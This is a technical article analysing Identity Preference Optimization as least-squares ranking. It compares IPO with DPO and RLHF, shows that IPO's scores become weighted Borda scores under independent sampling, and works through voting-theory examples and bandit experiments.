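# Identity Preference Optimization as Least-Squares Ranking: Borda Scores, Unanimity and Majority

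## The IPO loss and the voting rules it is compared with

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) trains a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* after finding that a popular method, Direct Preference Optimization, can move a model arbitrarily far from its starting point when the labels in a dataset all agree. IPO's loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is a squared error, so training amounts to linear regression on pairwise comparisons, which is closely related to a method in voting theory. This makes it possible to work out, often by hand, how IPO handles disagreement among people, and to judge the result by the standards that voting theorists apply to elections.

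### Preference data, the reference policy and two older methods

To collect preference data, someone samples two responses to a prompt from a model and asks a person which is better. Each answer is one label. If many people judge the same two responses, i and j, the preference probability P(i,j) is the share who pick i. P(i,j) and P(j,i) sum to one, and P(i,i) is 1/2 by convention. A value of 0.7 means that seven in ten people prefer i, not that each person is 70% sure. In the setup of Azar and colleagues, the only randomness is in which person is asked.

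The responses come from a sampling distribution μ, in practice usually that of an existing model. Under independent sampling, the two responses in a pair are drawn separately from μ, so the ordered pair (i,j) occurs with probability μ(i)μ(j).

Training starts from a model that already writes passable text. Researchers call a model a "policy" when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses, and the starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. To keep preference training from damaging the model, the objective includes a penalty for moving away from π_ref. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the trained model π produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The regularization strength τ multiplies the divergence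 in the objective. Some papers, including *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), write β for 1/τ.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the usual bridge from labels to scores. It gives each response a single number r and supposes that

P(i,j) = σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring i to j, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the difference of the two scores. If the scores are equal, people are evenly split, and if one is higher by 2, about 88% of people prefer that option. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages, first fitting the scores to the labels with the logistic loss and then training the language model to maximize its score minus τ times the KL divergence.

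Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the separate scoring model and takes the scores from the language model. The implicit score of a response is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the amount by which training has raised or lowered its log-probability. The gap between two responses is the difference between their implicit scores. DPO replaces r(i) − r(j) in RLHF's logistic loss with τ times this gap.

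### The general objective and the choice of Ψ

Azar and colleagues fit all of this into one formula. Take any non-decreasing function Ψ that turns a preference probability into a number, and choose the policy π to

maximize E[Ψ(P(y,y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the model in training and its opponent y′ comes from μ. The first term is a reward for beating a random opponent, and Ψ sets how much each level of P is worth.

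Suppose Ψ is the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y,y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′), and averaging over opponents leaves r(y) minus a constant that is the same for every y. This is RLHF's objective, and DPO has the same optimum. The proof connecting RLHF and DPO to the log-odds objective requires Bradley–Terry, but the two methods still agree with each other on preferences that no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce, provided the logistic loss has a minimizer.

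IPO is the case where Ψ is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. Training then maximizes the model's average probability of winning, minus the penalty.

IPO replaces the log-odds of P with P itself because the log-odds have no upper limit. Raising P from 0.50 to 0.60 adds about 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9933. At P = 1 the log-odds are infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing response probability zero, however large a finite τ makes the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Observed shares of exactly 0 or 1 are very common because real datasets have few labels per pair. If 80% of people prefer one response and three raters judge the pair, all three pick it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.512). With a single rater, the observed share is always 0 or 1.

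RLHF suffers less from this problem in practice, which Azar and colleagues attribute to underfitting in the reward model. The ideal scores would be infinite, but the fitted scores are finite, which keeps the language model closer to the reference policy. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it trains no reward model.

A bounded Ψ removes the problem because the reward can never exceed 1, so the KL penalty is weighed against a finite reward. In one of the paper's tests, raters were indifferent among 1,000 responses, and the training data held 1,000 random labels. The correct policy was the uniform one that training started from. At every τ tested, DPO concentrated on a few responses that had happened to win. IPO also failed at small τ but stayed near uniform once τ was large. This is a toy problem, but it isolates the defect well. Other bounded functions would cap the reward too, but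 the identity also turns the objective into a squared loss on individual labels.

### From labels to a regression

The sampled IPO loss is the average, over all labels in the dataset, of

(gap(winner, loser) − 1/(2τ))².

The odd-looking 1/(2τ) comes out of a symmetry argument. Azar and colleagues start from the loss (gap(y,y′) − I/τ)², where I is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′. That looks lopsided, with a target of 1/τ for a win and 0 for a loss. But the order in which somebody writes down a pair is arbitrary, so each label can enter twice, once as (winner, loser, 1) and once as (loser, winner, 0). Writing g for the gap of the winner over the loser, the average of the two terms is

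½[(g − 1/τ)² + (−g)²] = (g − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it. Every label therefore sets the same target, which is for the winner's implicit score to exceed the loser's by 1/(2τ). Unlike the logistic loss, the IPO loss penalizes overshooting this target as much as falling short of it.

Now fix one pair, i and j, and let g be the gap of i over j. A label in favor of i has the target +1/(2τ). A label in favor of j has the target −1/(2τ), because the same gap read from j's side changes sign. If a share P of the labels favor i, the average loss on the pair is

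P · (g − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − P) · (g + 1/(2τ))² = (g − (P − ½)/τ)² + P(1 − P)/τ².

Multiplying out both sides confirms the equation. The first term on the right is the ordinary regression error of the model's gap against the target (P − ½)/τ. The second is the variance of the labels, which measures how much the raters disagree and does not depend on the model.

The IPO loss can be large even when the fit is perfect. For example, if τ = 0.1 and 70% of people prefer i in a pair, each label has a target of +5 or −5, and the average target is 2, which equals (0.7 − 0.5)/0.1. A gap of 2 matches this average exactly, but the loss is still 21, all of it from disagreement among raters.

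Over a whole dataset, let w(i,j) be the share of labels that concern the pair {i,j}. The loss is then

Σ w(i,j) · (gap(i,j) − (P(i,j) − ½)/τ)² + constant,

with one term for each pair. It makes no difference to the minimum whether the raw labels go in one by one or somebody averages them first, as long as each pair keeps its weight. Some methods start from the averaged form. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives a version of IPO whose target is (2p − 1)/(2β), where p is an estimated preference probability. This is the target above with β in place of τ, although that paper also folds a factor of β into the gap. *VPO* (2026) estimates the probability from the number of votes on each side and uses the estimate as the target, in order to separate controversial pairs from clear ones.

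This rewriting makes no assumption about how the pairs were generated, but the proof that the sampled loss has the same optimum as "maximize the average probability of winning, minus the penalty" assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same μ. Under that condition, w(i,j) is proportional to μ(i)μ(j), and the optimum has a closed form. Without it, the regression is still well defined but may no longer solve the original problem.

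### The voting terms

A small election illustrates all the terms. Five raters rank three responses. Three rank A first, then B, then C. The other two rank B first, then C, then A. So P(A,B) = 0.6, P(A,C) = 0.6 and P(B,C) = 1.

With m candidates, the Borda count gives m points to a ballot's first choice, m − 1 to its second, and so on down to 1 (Fujishige and Nakada, 2026, *Scoring Rules as Least-Squares Estimators*). Here A gets 11 points, B gets 12 and C gets 7. A response's points on a ballot are one more than the number of responses it beats there, so its average can be computed from the preference probabilities without full ballots. For A, the average is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 points. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines the Borda score of a response as its average preference probability against an opponent drawn from the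 sampling distribution. This is the weighted Borda score. With uniform μ, it is 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C, which is the same order as the points.

Least-squares ranking, or HodgeRank, gives each item one score, chosen to minimize the weighted squared error between score differences and observed margins. A margin, as defined in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), is the share of wins minus the share of losses. In the example, A leads B by 0.2, B leads C by 1.0 and A leads C by 0.2. No scores can fit all three margins exactly, because the first two imply that A leads C by 1.2. With equal weights, least squares spreads the discrepancy of 1.0 evenly over the three pairs and gives scores of about 0.13 for A, 0.27 for B and −0.40 for C.

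The order is again Borda's because the least-squares score generalizes the Borda count to incomplete and imbalanced data, as *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) describes. IPO's target, (P − ½)/τ, is the margin 2P − 1 divided by 2τ, so its regression is the same least-squares problem in different units.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. Here A is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the other two responses by three raters to two. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner. If three voters rank the responses a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, each response beats one rival and loses to the other by two to one, and all three have the same Borda score.

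The remaining two terms are tests that a voting rule can pass or fail. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) use both in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* to judge methods for learning rewards. Unanimity, or the Pareto property, requires that if every voter prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. All five raters prefer B to C, so B must score higher than C. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule outputs that ranking. For the five raters, that ranking is A, B, C. In the three-voter cycle, no such ranking exists, so any output passes the test.

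According to Ge and colleagues, every standard voting method passes the unanimity test in the classical setting, but only some pass the majority test. The Borda count fails it in the example by putting B first, although most raters prefer A. Whether that is a flaw is partly a matter of taste, since two in five raters rank A last and none rank B last.

### Why a training loss amounts to a voting rule

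A voting rule turns people's preferences into a ranking. Minimizing a loss over preference data does the same, whether or not anyone intends it as a vote. It turns preference probabilities into one score per response, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. When preferences conflict, the loss function determines how much an error on one pair counts against an error on another, and therefore whose preferences prevail. An and Du (2026) write in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that every preference-learning objective contains a collective decision rule of this kind.

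Preprocessing the preference data can change the voting rule even if the loss stays the same. Many training pipelines replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's verdict, treating the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry fitting then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. For the five raters, this moves A from second place to first.

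The voting analysis applies whether raters' comparisons are treated as votes or as noisy evidence of a right answer, because the resulting ranking is the same. If each comparison has a right answer, fitting scores is estimation, and the question is which loss estimates best. This objection to talking about votes seems reasonable when one of the two responses contains an arithmetic mistake. It is harder to defend when the responses differ in bluntness or politics, where Ge and colleagues argue that people can have legitimate differences rooted in their values.

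The analogy with voting works best for one prompt and a fixed, finite set of responses, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce unlimited responses. An and Du warn against carelessly applying voting theorems to language models, as do Halpern and colleagues.

Some researchers now start with the voting rule they want and choose a loss to produce it. *Differential Voting* (2026) tests losses meant to recover Copeland's rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. *EGGROLL-IPO* uses an online version of IPO because naive aggregation would give Borda scores rather than the intended maximal lottery, a rule that picks a winner at random with carefully chosen odds. IPO with a fixed μ is the simple regression above, but in online IPO both responses come from the model in training, so μ changes as the model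 learns. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proved that the optimum of online IPO is an equilibrium of a game between two copies of the policy.

### Scores, probabilities and the tabular assumption

A trained model's responses can be ranked by implicit score or by the probability that the model gives them, and the two rankings are easy to confuse. Suppose the reference policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the trained model produces them 70% and 30% of the time. B's implicit score is log(0.30/0.20), about 0.41, and A's is log(0.70/0.80), about −0.13. B's implicit score is higher by 0.54, yet the model still answers A more than twice as often. At τ = 0.5, IPO converges to these probabilities if about 77% of raters prefer B.

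The voting results concern the first ranking. The reference policy determines each response's starting probability, and the preferences determine how far training moves it from there. Chen and colleagues assume a uniform reference policy in much of their analysis, which makes the two rankings coincide. They note that their results carry over to other reference policies when responses are ranked by their change from the reference instead of their final probability. So when IPO "ranks B above A", B has the higher implicit score, but a user who samples from the model may still see mostly A.

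Finally, the tabular assumption gives each response its own free score, as if the model were a table with one adjustable entry per response. Training can then raise one score without changing any other. The probabilities must still sum to one, but this doesn't restrict the gaps between scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged. Chen and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues both make the tabular assumption in their idealized analyses, and both also assume that the preference probabilities are known exactly. Real language models violate the tabular assumption because the same weights produce every response, so changing one response's score usually changes others. The assumption is useful because any failure in a tabular model must come from the loss or the choice of pairs, not from a model too rigid to fit the data. The cases that follow keep it until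 responses have to share features.

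## A single pair of responses: near-unanimous and contested preferences

The smallest tabular model has two responses and one number to learn, the gap g between them. There is no other pair to fit, so the optimal gap depends only on how a loss converts agreement among raters into a change in the model. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the first response to the second.

### The optimal gap under each loss

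IPO's average loss on a pair is (g − (p − ½)/τ)² plus a term that does not involve g, so the minimum is at

g = (p − ½)/τ.

DPO's average loss on the same pair is

−p · log σ(τg) − (1 − p) · log σ(−τg).

Its derivative with respect to g is τ(σ(τg) − p), which is zero when σ(τg) = p. Solving for g gives

g = log(p/(1 − p))/τ.

The sampling distribution μ appears in neither formula because two responses form only one informative pair, and sampling it more often multiplies the whole loss by a constant. The original objective leads to the same conclusion. Azar and colleagues take p = 1 and a uniform μ, which gives the first response an average preference probability of 3/4 and the second 1/4. If μ instead draws the first response 90% of the time, the averages fall to 0.55 and 0.05 but still differ by 1/2. With three or more responses, μ generally matters.

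The table gives both gaps multiplied by τ. The last column is the slope of the DPO gap, also multiplied by τ. The corresponding slope for IPO is always 1.

| Share p | IPO gap × τ | DPO gap × τ | DPO slope × τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 4.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 6.3 |
| 0.98 | 0.48 | 3.89 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 101 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |

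Both gaps are positive whenever p is above one half, so with two responses both losses favor the majority's choice, but they move the model by different amounts. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1/τ to the gap under IPO and about 0.41/τ under DPO. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 adds only 0.01/τ under IPO but about 0.70/τ under DPO.

The slope of IPO's gap is 1/τ everywhere, so if one rater in a hundred changes sides, the gap moves by 0.01/τ, whether the vote was 50 to 50 or 98 to 2. DPO's slope is 1/(τp(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. Under DPO, halving the dissenters from 2% to 1% widens the gap about as much as turning an even split into a two-thirds majority, because each change roughly doubles the odds. IPO's gap is proportional to the margin of victory, and an 80% majority already produces 60% of the largest possible gap. Under DPO, the size of the gap depends mainly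 on how rare the dissenters are, so an 80% majority produces only 30% of the gap at 99%.

The same value of τ regularizes DPO and IPO by different amounts. Near an even split, DPO's gap grows four times as fast with p as IPO's, so a fairer comparison gives DPO a τ four times as large. The two gaps are then nearly equal for contested pairs. In units of IPO's 1/τ, both are about 0.10 at p = 0.6, and at p = 0.8 they are 0.35 for DPO and 0.30 for IPO. At p = 0.99 they are 1.15 and 0.49. Most of the difference between the methods that no choice of τ can remove is therefore in how they treat near-unanimous pairs.

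### Unanimous labels and small samples

At p = 1, IPO's gap is at most 1/(2τ), so training can multiply the odds of the first response over the second by at most e^(1/(2τ)), which is 1.65 at τ = 1 and 148 at τ = 0.1. If the reference policy is uniform, the trained model gives the first response 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. The bound therefore always exists, but a small τ still allows a nearly deterministic model.

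When p = 1, DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−τg)), which keeps falling as g grows, so no finite gap minimizes it for any τ.

A response with a true preference share of 0.8 can easily win every comparison in a small sample, which is the example Azar and colleagues use. IPO then fits a gap of 0.5/τ instead of 0.3/τ. At τ = 1, with a uniform reference policy, the model gives the popular response 62% of the time instead of 57%. DPO fits an infinite gap instead of 1.39/τ, so under the same conditions the model gives the popular response 100% of the time instead of 80%.

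IPO's errors also cancel on average. With three raters and a true share of 0.8, the observed share is 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0, with probabilities of 51.2%, 38.4%, 9.6% and 0.8%. Averaging the four IPO gaps with these weights gives exactly 0.3/τ because the gap is linear in the observed share. DPO's gap has no average here because it is positive infinity when the observed share is 1 and negative infinity when it is 0.

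When agreement is high, even a large number of labels may not keep the DPO gap finite. If 99% of people prefer a response, a hundred raters will still be unanimous about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366), and unanimity makes the gap infinite.

### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandit problems, in which a learner chooses from a short fixed list of actions, each standing for a response. In the first two experiments, the policy was three adjustable numbers that a softmax turned into probabilities for responses a, b and c. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine labels, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The long training matters because DPO can approach an infinite gap only gradually.

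The first dataset had one label per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO converged to always choosing a at every τ tested, while IPO kept the probabilities spread out when τ was large. With a uniform reference policy, the exact IPO optimum for these labels spaces the scores of a, b and c evenly, 1/(3τ) apart, which gives the following probabilities.

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
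| IPO, τ = 10 | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 44.8% | 32.1% | 23.0% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 96.4% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| DPO, any τ | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the second experiment, one response never won. DPO drove its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it gradually as regularization weakened. Azar and colleagues consider this the more common problem in real data. When there are many possible responses and few labels, most responses appear at most once. A response that appears once has a good chance of having lost, but a single loss is weak evidence that the model should never produce it again.

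The dataset printed for this experiment can't have produced the reported result. It contains only a beating b and b beating a, so both losses depend only on the gap between a and b, and neither would move c. The printed list probably omits a label in which b beats c. With that label added, IPO's optimum gives c a probability of 23% at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.1, down from one third, and DPO's gives it zero.

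A final test used four responses and known preference probabilities. The first response beat the second with probability 0.99 but lost to the third and fourth with probability 0.75. The fourth beat each of the others with probability 0.75. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth response and DPO the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the first response's lopsided win over the second. That explanation fits the slopes above but not these probabilities. When every pair has equal weight, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by total wins, and the fourth response has the most. It also has the highest average log-odds. DPO's exact optimum should therefore rank it first too, so the reported choice must have another cause in the run, perhaps uneven sampling or incomplete training. IPO's optimum gives the fourth response about 78% and the first about 12%.

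The four-response test is therefore poor evidence that DPO gives too much weight to lopsided wins. The first two experiments support the narrower claim that unanimous labels disable DPO's regularization. That claim also follows from the algebra.

### DPO with deterministic labels since then

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reused the three-response design but generated preferences from a Bradley–Terry model, so that every preference probability lay strictly between 0 and 1. This separated the effect of unanimous labels from the effect of the loss. DPO's regularization worked in this setting. With a coefficient of 100, both DPO and IPO stayed at the reference policy, and with a coefficient of 0.00001, both put nearly all their probability on the best response. The paper proves that DPO moves between these extremes as long as no preference probability is 0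 or 1. IPO does so without that condition because its reward is bounded.

Many public datasets violate the condition because they have only one label per prompt. Hu and colleagues show that DPO's minimizers are then independent of the reference policy at every positive τ. Once the losing response's probability reaches zero, the loss is zero for any reference policy and any distribution of the remaining probability.

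IPO and DPO share a weakness. Both losses measure the gap from the reference policy, whether or not that policy was already good. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response and the reference policy already produces it 80% of the time. At τ = 1, DPO raises this to 94% and IPO to 84%. If the goal was to match the raters' split, both methods make the model worse, though IPO does less damage.

IPO behaves better in theory, but it does not reliably outperform other methods in practice. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with its own. After a correction for answer length, the model won 16.7% of comparisons when trained with DPO and 13.3% with IPO, up from 4.0% before preference training. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*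 (2024) describes a Hugging Face comparison in which IPO had the advantage with one base model but not with another.

In practice, DPO avoids the degenerate solution partly because nobody minimizes its loss completely. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point to early stopping, weight decay and limited model capacity. The proof that DPO solves the RLHF problem doesn't hold under these constraints, so that equivalence can't fully explain DPO's practical success. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze DPO, IPO and similar losses over a finite number of training steps, whereas earlier theory assumed convergence. Other theory excludes the problem by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) considers only policies with finite log-ratios and assumes that the loss attains its minimum, which DPO's loss doesn't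 do for one unanimous pair in a tabular model.

When there are only two responses, their probabilities sum to one, so the gap determines both. Real models have many possible responses, and the gap then fixes only the ratio between the winner's and the loser's probabilities. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, observe that multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. The gap can also widen while the winner becomes less likely, if the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to push both probabilities toward zero. IPO's finite target limits how far the ratio can move, but Jiang and colleagues point out that IPO doesn't keep the individual probabilities near the reference policy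 either.

### The cost of the bound

The squared loss that bounds IPO's gap can penalize overshooting the target as heavily as getting the order wrong. At τ = 0.1, a label's target is 5. A model with a gap of 11 in the correct direction misses by 6 and has a loss of 36. A model that ranks the two responses backwards, with a gap of −1, also misses by 6 and has the same loss. DPO's loss is 0.29 for the first model and 0.74 for the second.

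This does no harm with one pair, because a tabular model can hit the target exactly. With several pairs, the gaps can constrain one another so that the model cannot hit every target. In the first bandit dataset, all three labels have the target 1/(2τ), but the gap of a over c must equal the sum of the gaps of a over b and b over c. If those two gaps hit their targets, the gap of a over c is twice its target. The least-squares solution sets the two smaller gaps to 1/(3τ), a third below target, and the gap of a over c to 2/(3τ), a third above. Fitting one correct, unanimous preference therefore shrinks the gaps for two others. The order is still correct here, but sufficiently uneven sampling can make the same mechanism reverse a unanimous preference.

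The squared loss can also make training less stable. Its gradient grows in proportion to the distance between the gap and its target, whereas the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to the gap never exceeds τ. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu and colleagues warn that IPO's target, 1/(2τ), can be arbitrarily large, which can destabilize gradient descent.

IPO's loss also gives every label the same weight, even though labels on contested pairs are noisier. The variance of a 0-or-1 label, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and about 0.01 for a pair at 99%, about 25 times lower. The linear probability model, which economists use to fit a yes-or-no outcome by ordinary least squares, has the same problem. Its estimates are right on average if the true relationship is linear, but they are less precise than they could be.

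The standard remedy is to weight each observation by the inverse of its variance. This fails with few labels, because a unanimous sample has an estimated variance of zero and would get infinite weight. IPO was meant to avoid this kind of problem. The logistic loss makes a similar adjustment automatically. For small errors, its excess loss on a pair is roughly the squared error in the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), so an error of one percentage point adds about 25 times as much loss when p is near 99% as when it is near 50%.

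### When each treatment is appropriate

The case for log-odds is strongest when the data follow Bradley–Terry, because preference strengths then add on the log-odds scale. If 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, the model predicts that 98.8% prefer A to C. Adding linear margins instead predicts 130%, which is impossible. If both majorities are 60%, the two methods predict 69% and 70%, so the choice of scale matters little for contested pairs.

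Under Bradley–Terry, DPO can also correct for rater noise. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), the right coefficient in DPO's loss is the weight on the KL penalty divided by the scale of that noise. Then the optimal gap equals the true difference in quality divided by the KL weight, however noisy the raters are. IPO's gap doesn't recover this difference, because it flattens out as agreement approaches 100%.

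Linear margins suit data with few labels per pair, where the true preference rate may easily be 80% even though every observed label agrees. They also suit comparisons treated as votes, since every rater then has the same influence on the gap. Under DPO, the gap grows by about 0.04/τ when the vote moves from 50–50 to 51–49, and by about 0.70/τ when it moves from 98–2 to 99–1. That difference is hard to justify if the raters are expressing values, but easier if their labels are evidence about which answer is correct, because rare errors then imply a large difference in quality.

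Label smoothing can also bound the gap, without a squared loss. Argilla notes that Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, answered the case for IPO with a short note proposing modifications to DPO. His version treats each label as having a small chance ε of being wrong. An observed share of 1 then counts as 1 − ε, so the gap can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε)/τ, which is 2.20/τ when ε = 0.1. Smoothing also shrinks the gap for ordinary majorities. At p = 0.8, with the same ε, it falls from 1.39/τ to 1.05/τ.

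## All responses compared under independent sampling: the scores become Borda scores

With three or more responses, usually no set of scores meets every target, so least squares gives the closest fit. If both responses in every pair come independently from the same distribution μ, each response's implicit score in that fit is its weighted Borda score divided by τ, plus a constant shared by all responses.

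### Solving the regression

Write s(i) for the implicit score of response i, and assume that μ gives every response a positive probability. The ordered pair (i,j) occurs with probability μ(i)μ(j), so the loss, apart from its constant, is

Σ μ(i)μ(j) · (s(i) − s(j) − (P(i,j) − ½)/τ)²,

summed over all ordered pairs. A pair that contains the same response twice adds nothing, because its gap and its target are both zero.

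At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. The score s(k) appears only in pairs that contain k, so (after dropping a factor of 4) its equation is

μ(k) · Σ μ(j) · (s(k) − s(j) − (P(k,j) − ½)/τ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the opponents j. In other words, each response's errors average to zero over its opponents.

Now divide by μ(k). The weights μ(j) sum to one, so the first term is just s(k). The second is the average score of all responses, s̄. The sum of μ(j)P(k,j) is the weighted Borda score of k, B(k). This leaves

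s(k) = (B(k) − ½)/τ + s̄.

The constant s̄ cancels in every gap. The gap between any two responses is therefore (B(i) − B(j))/τ, and the trained policy is

π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) · e^(B(i)/τ).

Chen and colleagues derive the same result in matrix form, with β for 1/τ. Stacking the equations for all responses gives

(Diag(μ) − μμᵀ) s = Diag(μ)(Pμ − ½·1)/τ,

where Diag(μ) has the entries of μ on its diagonal and 1 is a vector of ones. The matrix on the left is the graph Laplacian of the comparison graph. Its diagonal entry for response i is the total weight of i's comparisons with other responses, μ(i)(1 − μ(i)), and its entry for two different responses is minus the weight of their pair, −μ(i)μ(j). *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* gives the corresponding equation for arbitrary weights, which generally has no such tidy solution. Here, dividing each row by μ(i) yields s = Pμ/τ plus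 a constant, and the entries of Pμ are the weighted Borda scores.

The step where μ(k) cancels relies on independent sampling. Because the weight of a pair is the product μ(i)μ(j), every response is compared with the same mix of opponents, and the same average s̄ appears in every equation. If some responses were compared mainly with weak opponents, the average would differ between equations, and the scores would have to correct for that. In the proof by Chen and colleagues, this step is the identity W + Wᵀ = μμᵀ, where W(i,j) = μ(i)μ(j)P(i,j) is the frequency of labels in which i beats j.

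### The same answer from the original objective

Azar and colleagues derive this solution by starting from IPO's objective, which is the average probability of beating an opponent from μ, minus the KL penalty. The reward for producing response i is therefore B(i). The best policy for any reward with a KL penalty is the reference policy multiplied by e^(reward/τ), so IPO's optimum is what RLHF would produce with Borda scores as rewards. Azar and colleagues note that estimating these rewards and then running reinforcement learning can take a lot of resources, so they look for a loss that works directly on labels.

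The first part of their argument considers a squared loss whose target for each pair is (B(i) − B(j))/τ. The optimal policy makes this loss zero, and their Theorem 2 proves that no other policy does. The loss is quadratic in the scores and flat only in the direction that adds the same constant to every score.

The theorem requires μ and the reference policy to cover the same responses. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which μ draws only the first two. The labels then determine the ratio between the policy's probabilities for those two, but the third can have any probability.

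The loss that IPO minimizes has a different target for each pair, (P(i,j) − ½)/τ, set by that pair's labels. Proposition 3 proves that the two losses still differ only by a constant. Once the squares are expanded, only the products of gap and target could differ in a way that affects the model. The gap is s(i) − s(j), so each score can be averaged over its opponents separately, and averaging P(i,j) over j gives B(i). In both losses, the average product is the average of (2B(i) − 1)s(i)/τ. The proof uses independence for the averaging and relies on the average Borda score always being ½.

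### A worked example

Suppose 80% of people prefer x to y, 60% prefer y to z and 70% prefer x to z. With uniform μ, the Borda scores are

- x: (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.667
- y: (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.433
- z: (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3 = 0.400

The 0.5 in each line comes from comparing the response with itself. The table shows every gap multiplied by τ and includes DPO's gaps for later comparison.

| Pair | Share preferring the first | IPO target | IPO gap | Error | DPO gap |
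|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 0.80 | 0.300 | 0.233 | −0.067 | 1.03 |
| y over z | 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.033 | −0.067 | 0.15 |
| x over z | 0.70 | 0.200 | 0.267 | +0.067 | 1.17 |

The first two targets imply that x should lead z by 0.4, but the third target is 0.2. Least squares spreads the 0.2 discrepancy evenly over the three pairs, so each gap misses its target by 0.067. These errors are the cyclic part of the preferences, which no scores can fit.

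With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the trained model gives x 85.7% of the time, y 8.3% and z 6.0%. At τ = 1, the shares are 39.1%, 31.0% and 29.9%.

The gaps in the table are smaller than 1/(2τ), the limit for two responses, but with more responses a gap can exceed it. If everyone ranks a first and b last, the gap between them is (1 − (μ(a) + μ(b))/2)/τ, which approaches 1/τ as both responses become rare.

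### How the choice of opponents changes the ranking

If the same raters compare responses drawn 50% of the time from x, 30% from y and 20% from z, the Borda score of x becomes 0.63, and y and z tie at 0.37. The raters' preferences haven't changed, but x is now the most common opponent, and y wins only 20% of its comparisons with x, whereas z wins 30%.

For these preferences, y's Borda score minus z's is 0.1 × (1 − 2μ(x)), so y ranks above z only if μ draws x less than half the time. Since x is the best response, a better model would probably produce it more often. Collecting new comparisons from an improved model could therefore reverse the order of y and z.

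The errors are no longer equal either. The gap of x over y is off by 0.04, x over z by 0.06 and y over z by 0.10. Each error is inversely proportional to how often the pair comes up, so the most frequent pair gets the best fit.

A weighted Borda score includes a response's ties with itself, so it also differs slightly from the response's raw win rate, which is the share of its comparisons with other responses that it wins in the data. In the tied example, y wins 31.4% of these comparisons and z wins 33.8%. Sorting by raw win rate would put z ahead, although IPO gives the two the same score.

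Two responses keep the same order under every μ only if one of them does at least as well as the other against every opponent. If a does worse than b against some opponent c, a μ that almost always draws c will put b ahead. Chen and colleagues identify a class of preferences for which IPO gives the same order under every μ. They call preferences strongly transitive if the responses have an order in which, whenever i comes before j and j before k, the preference for i over k is at least as strong as the preferences for i over j and for j over k. IPO recovers this order. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy the condition, but the example fails it because 80% prefer x to y and only 70% prefer x to z.

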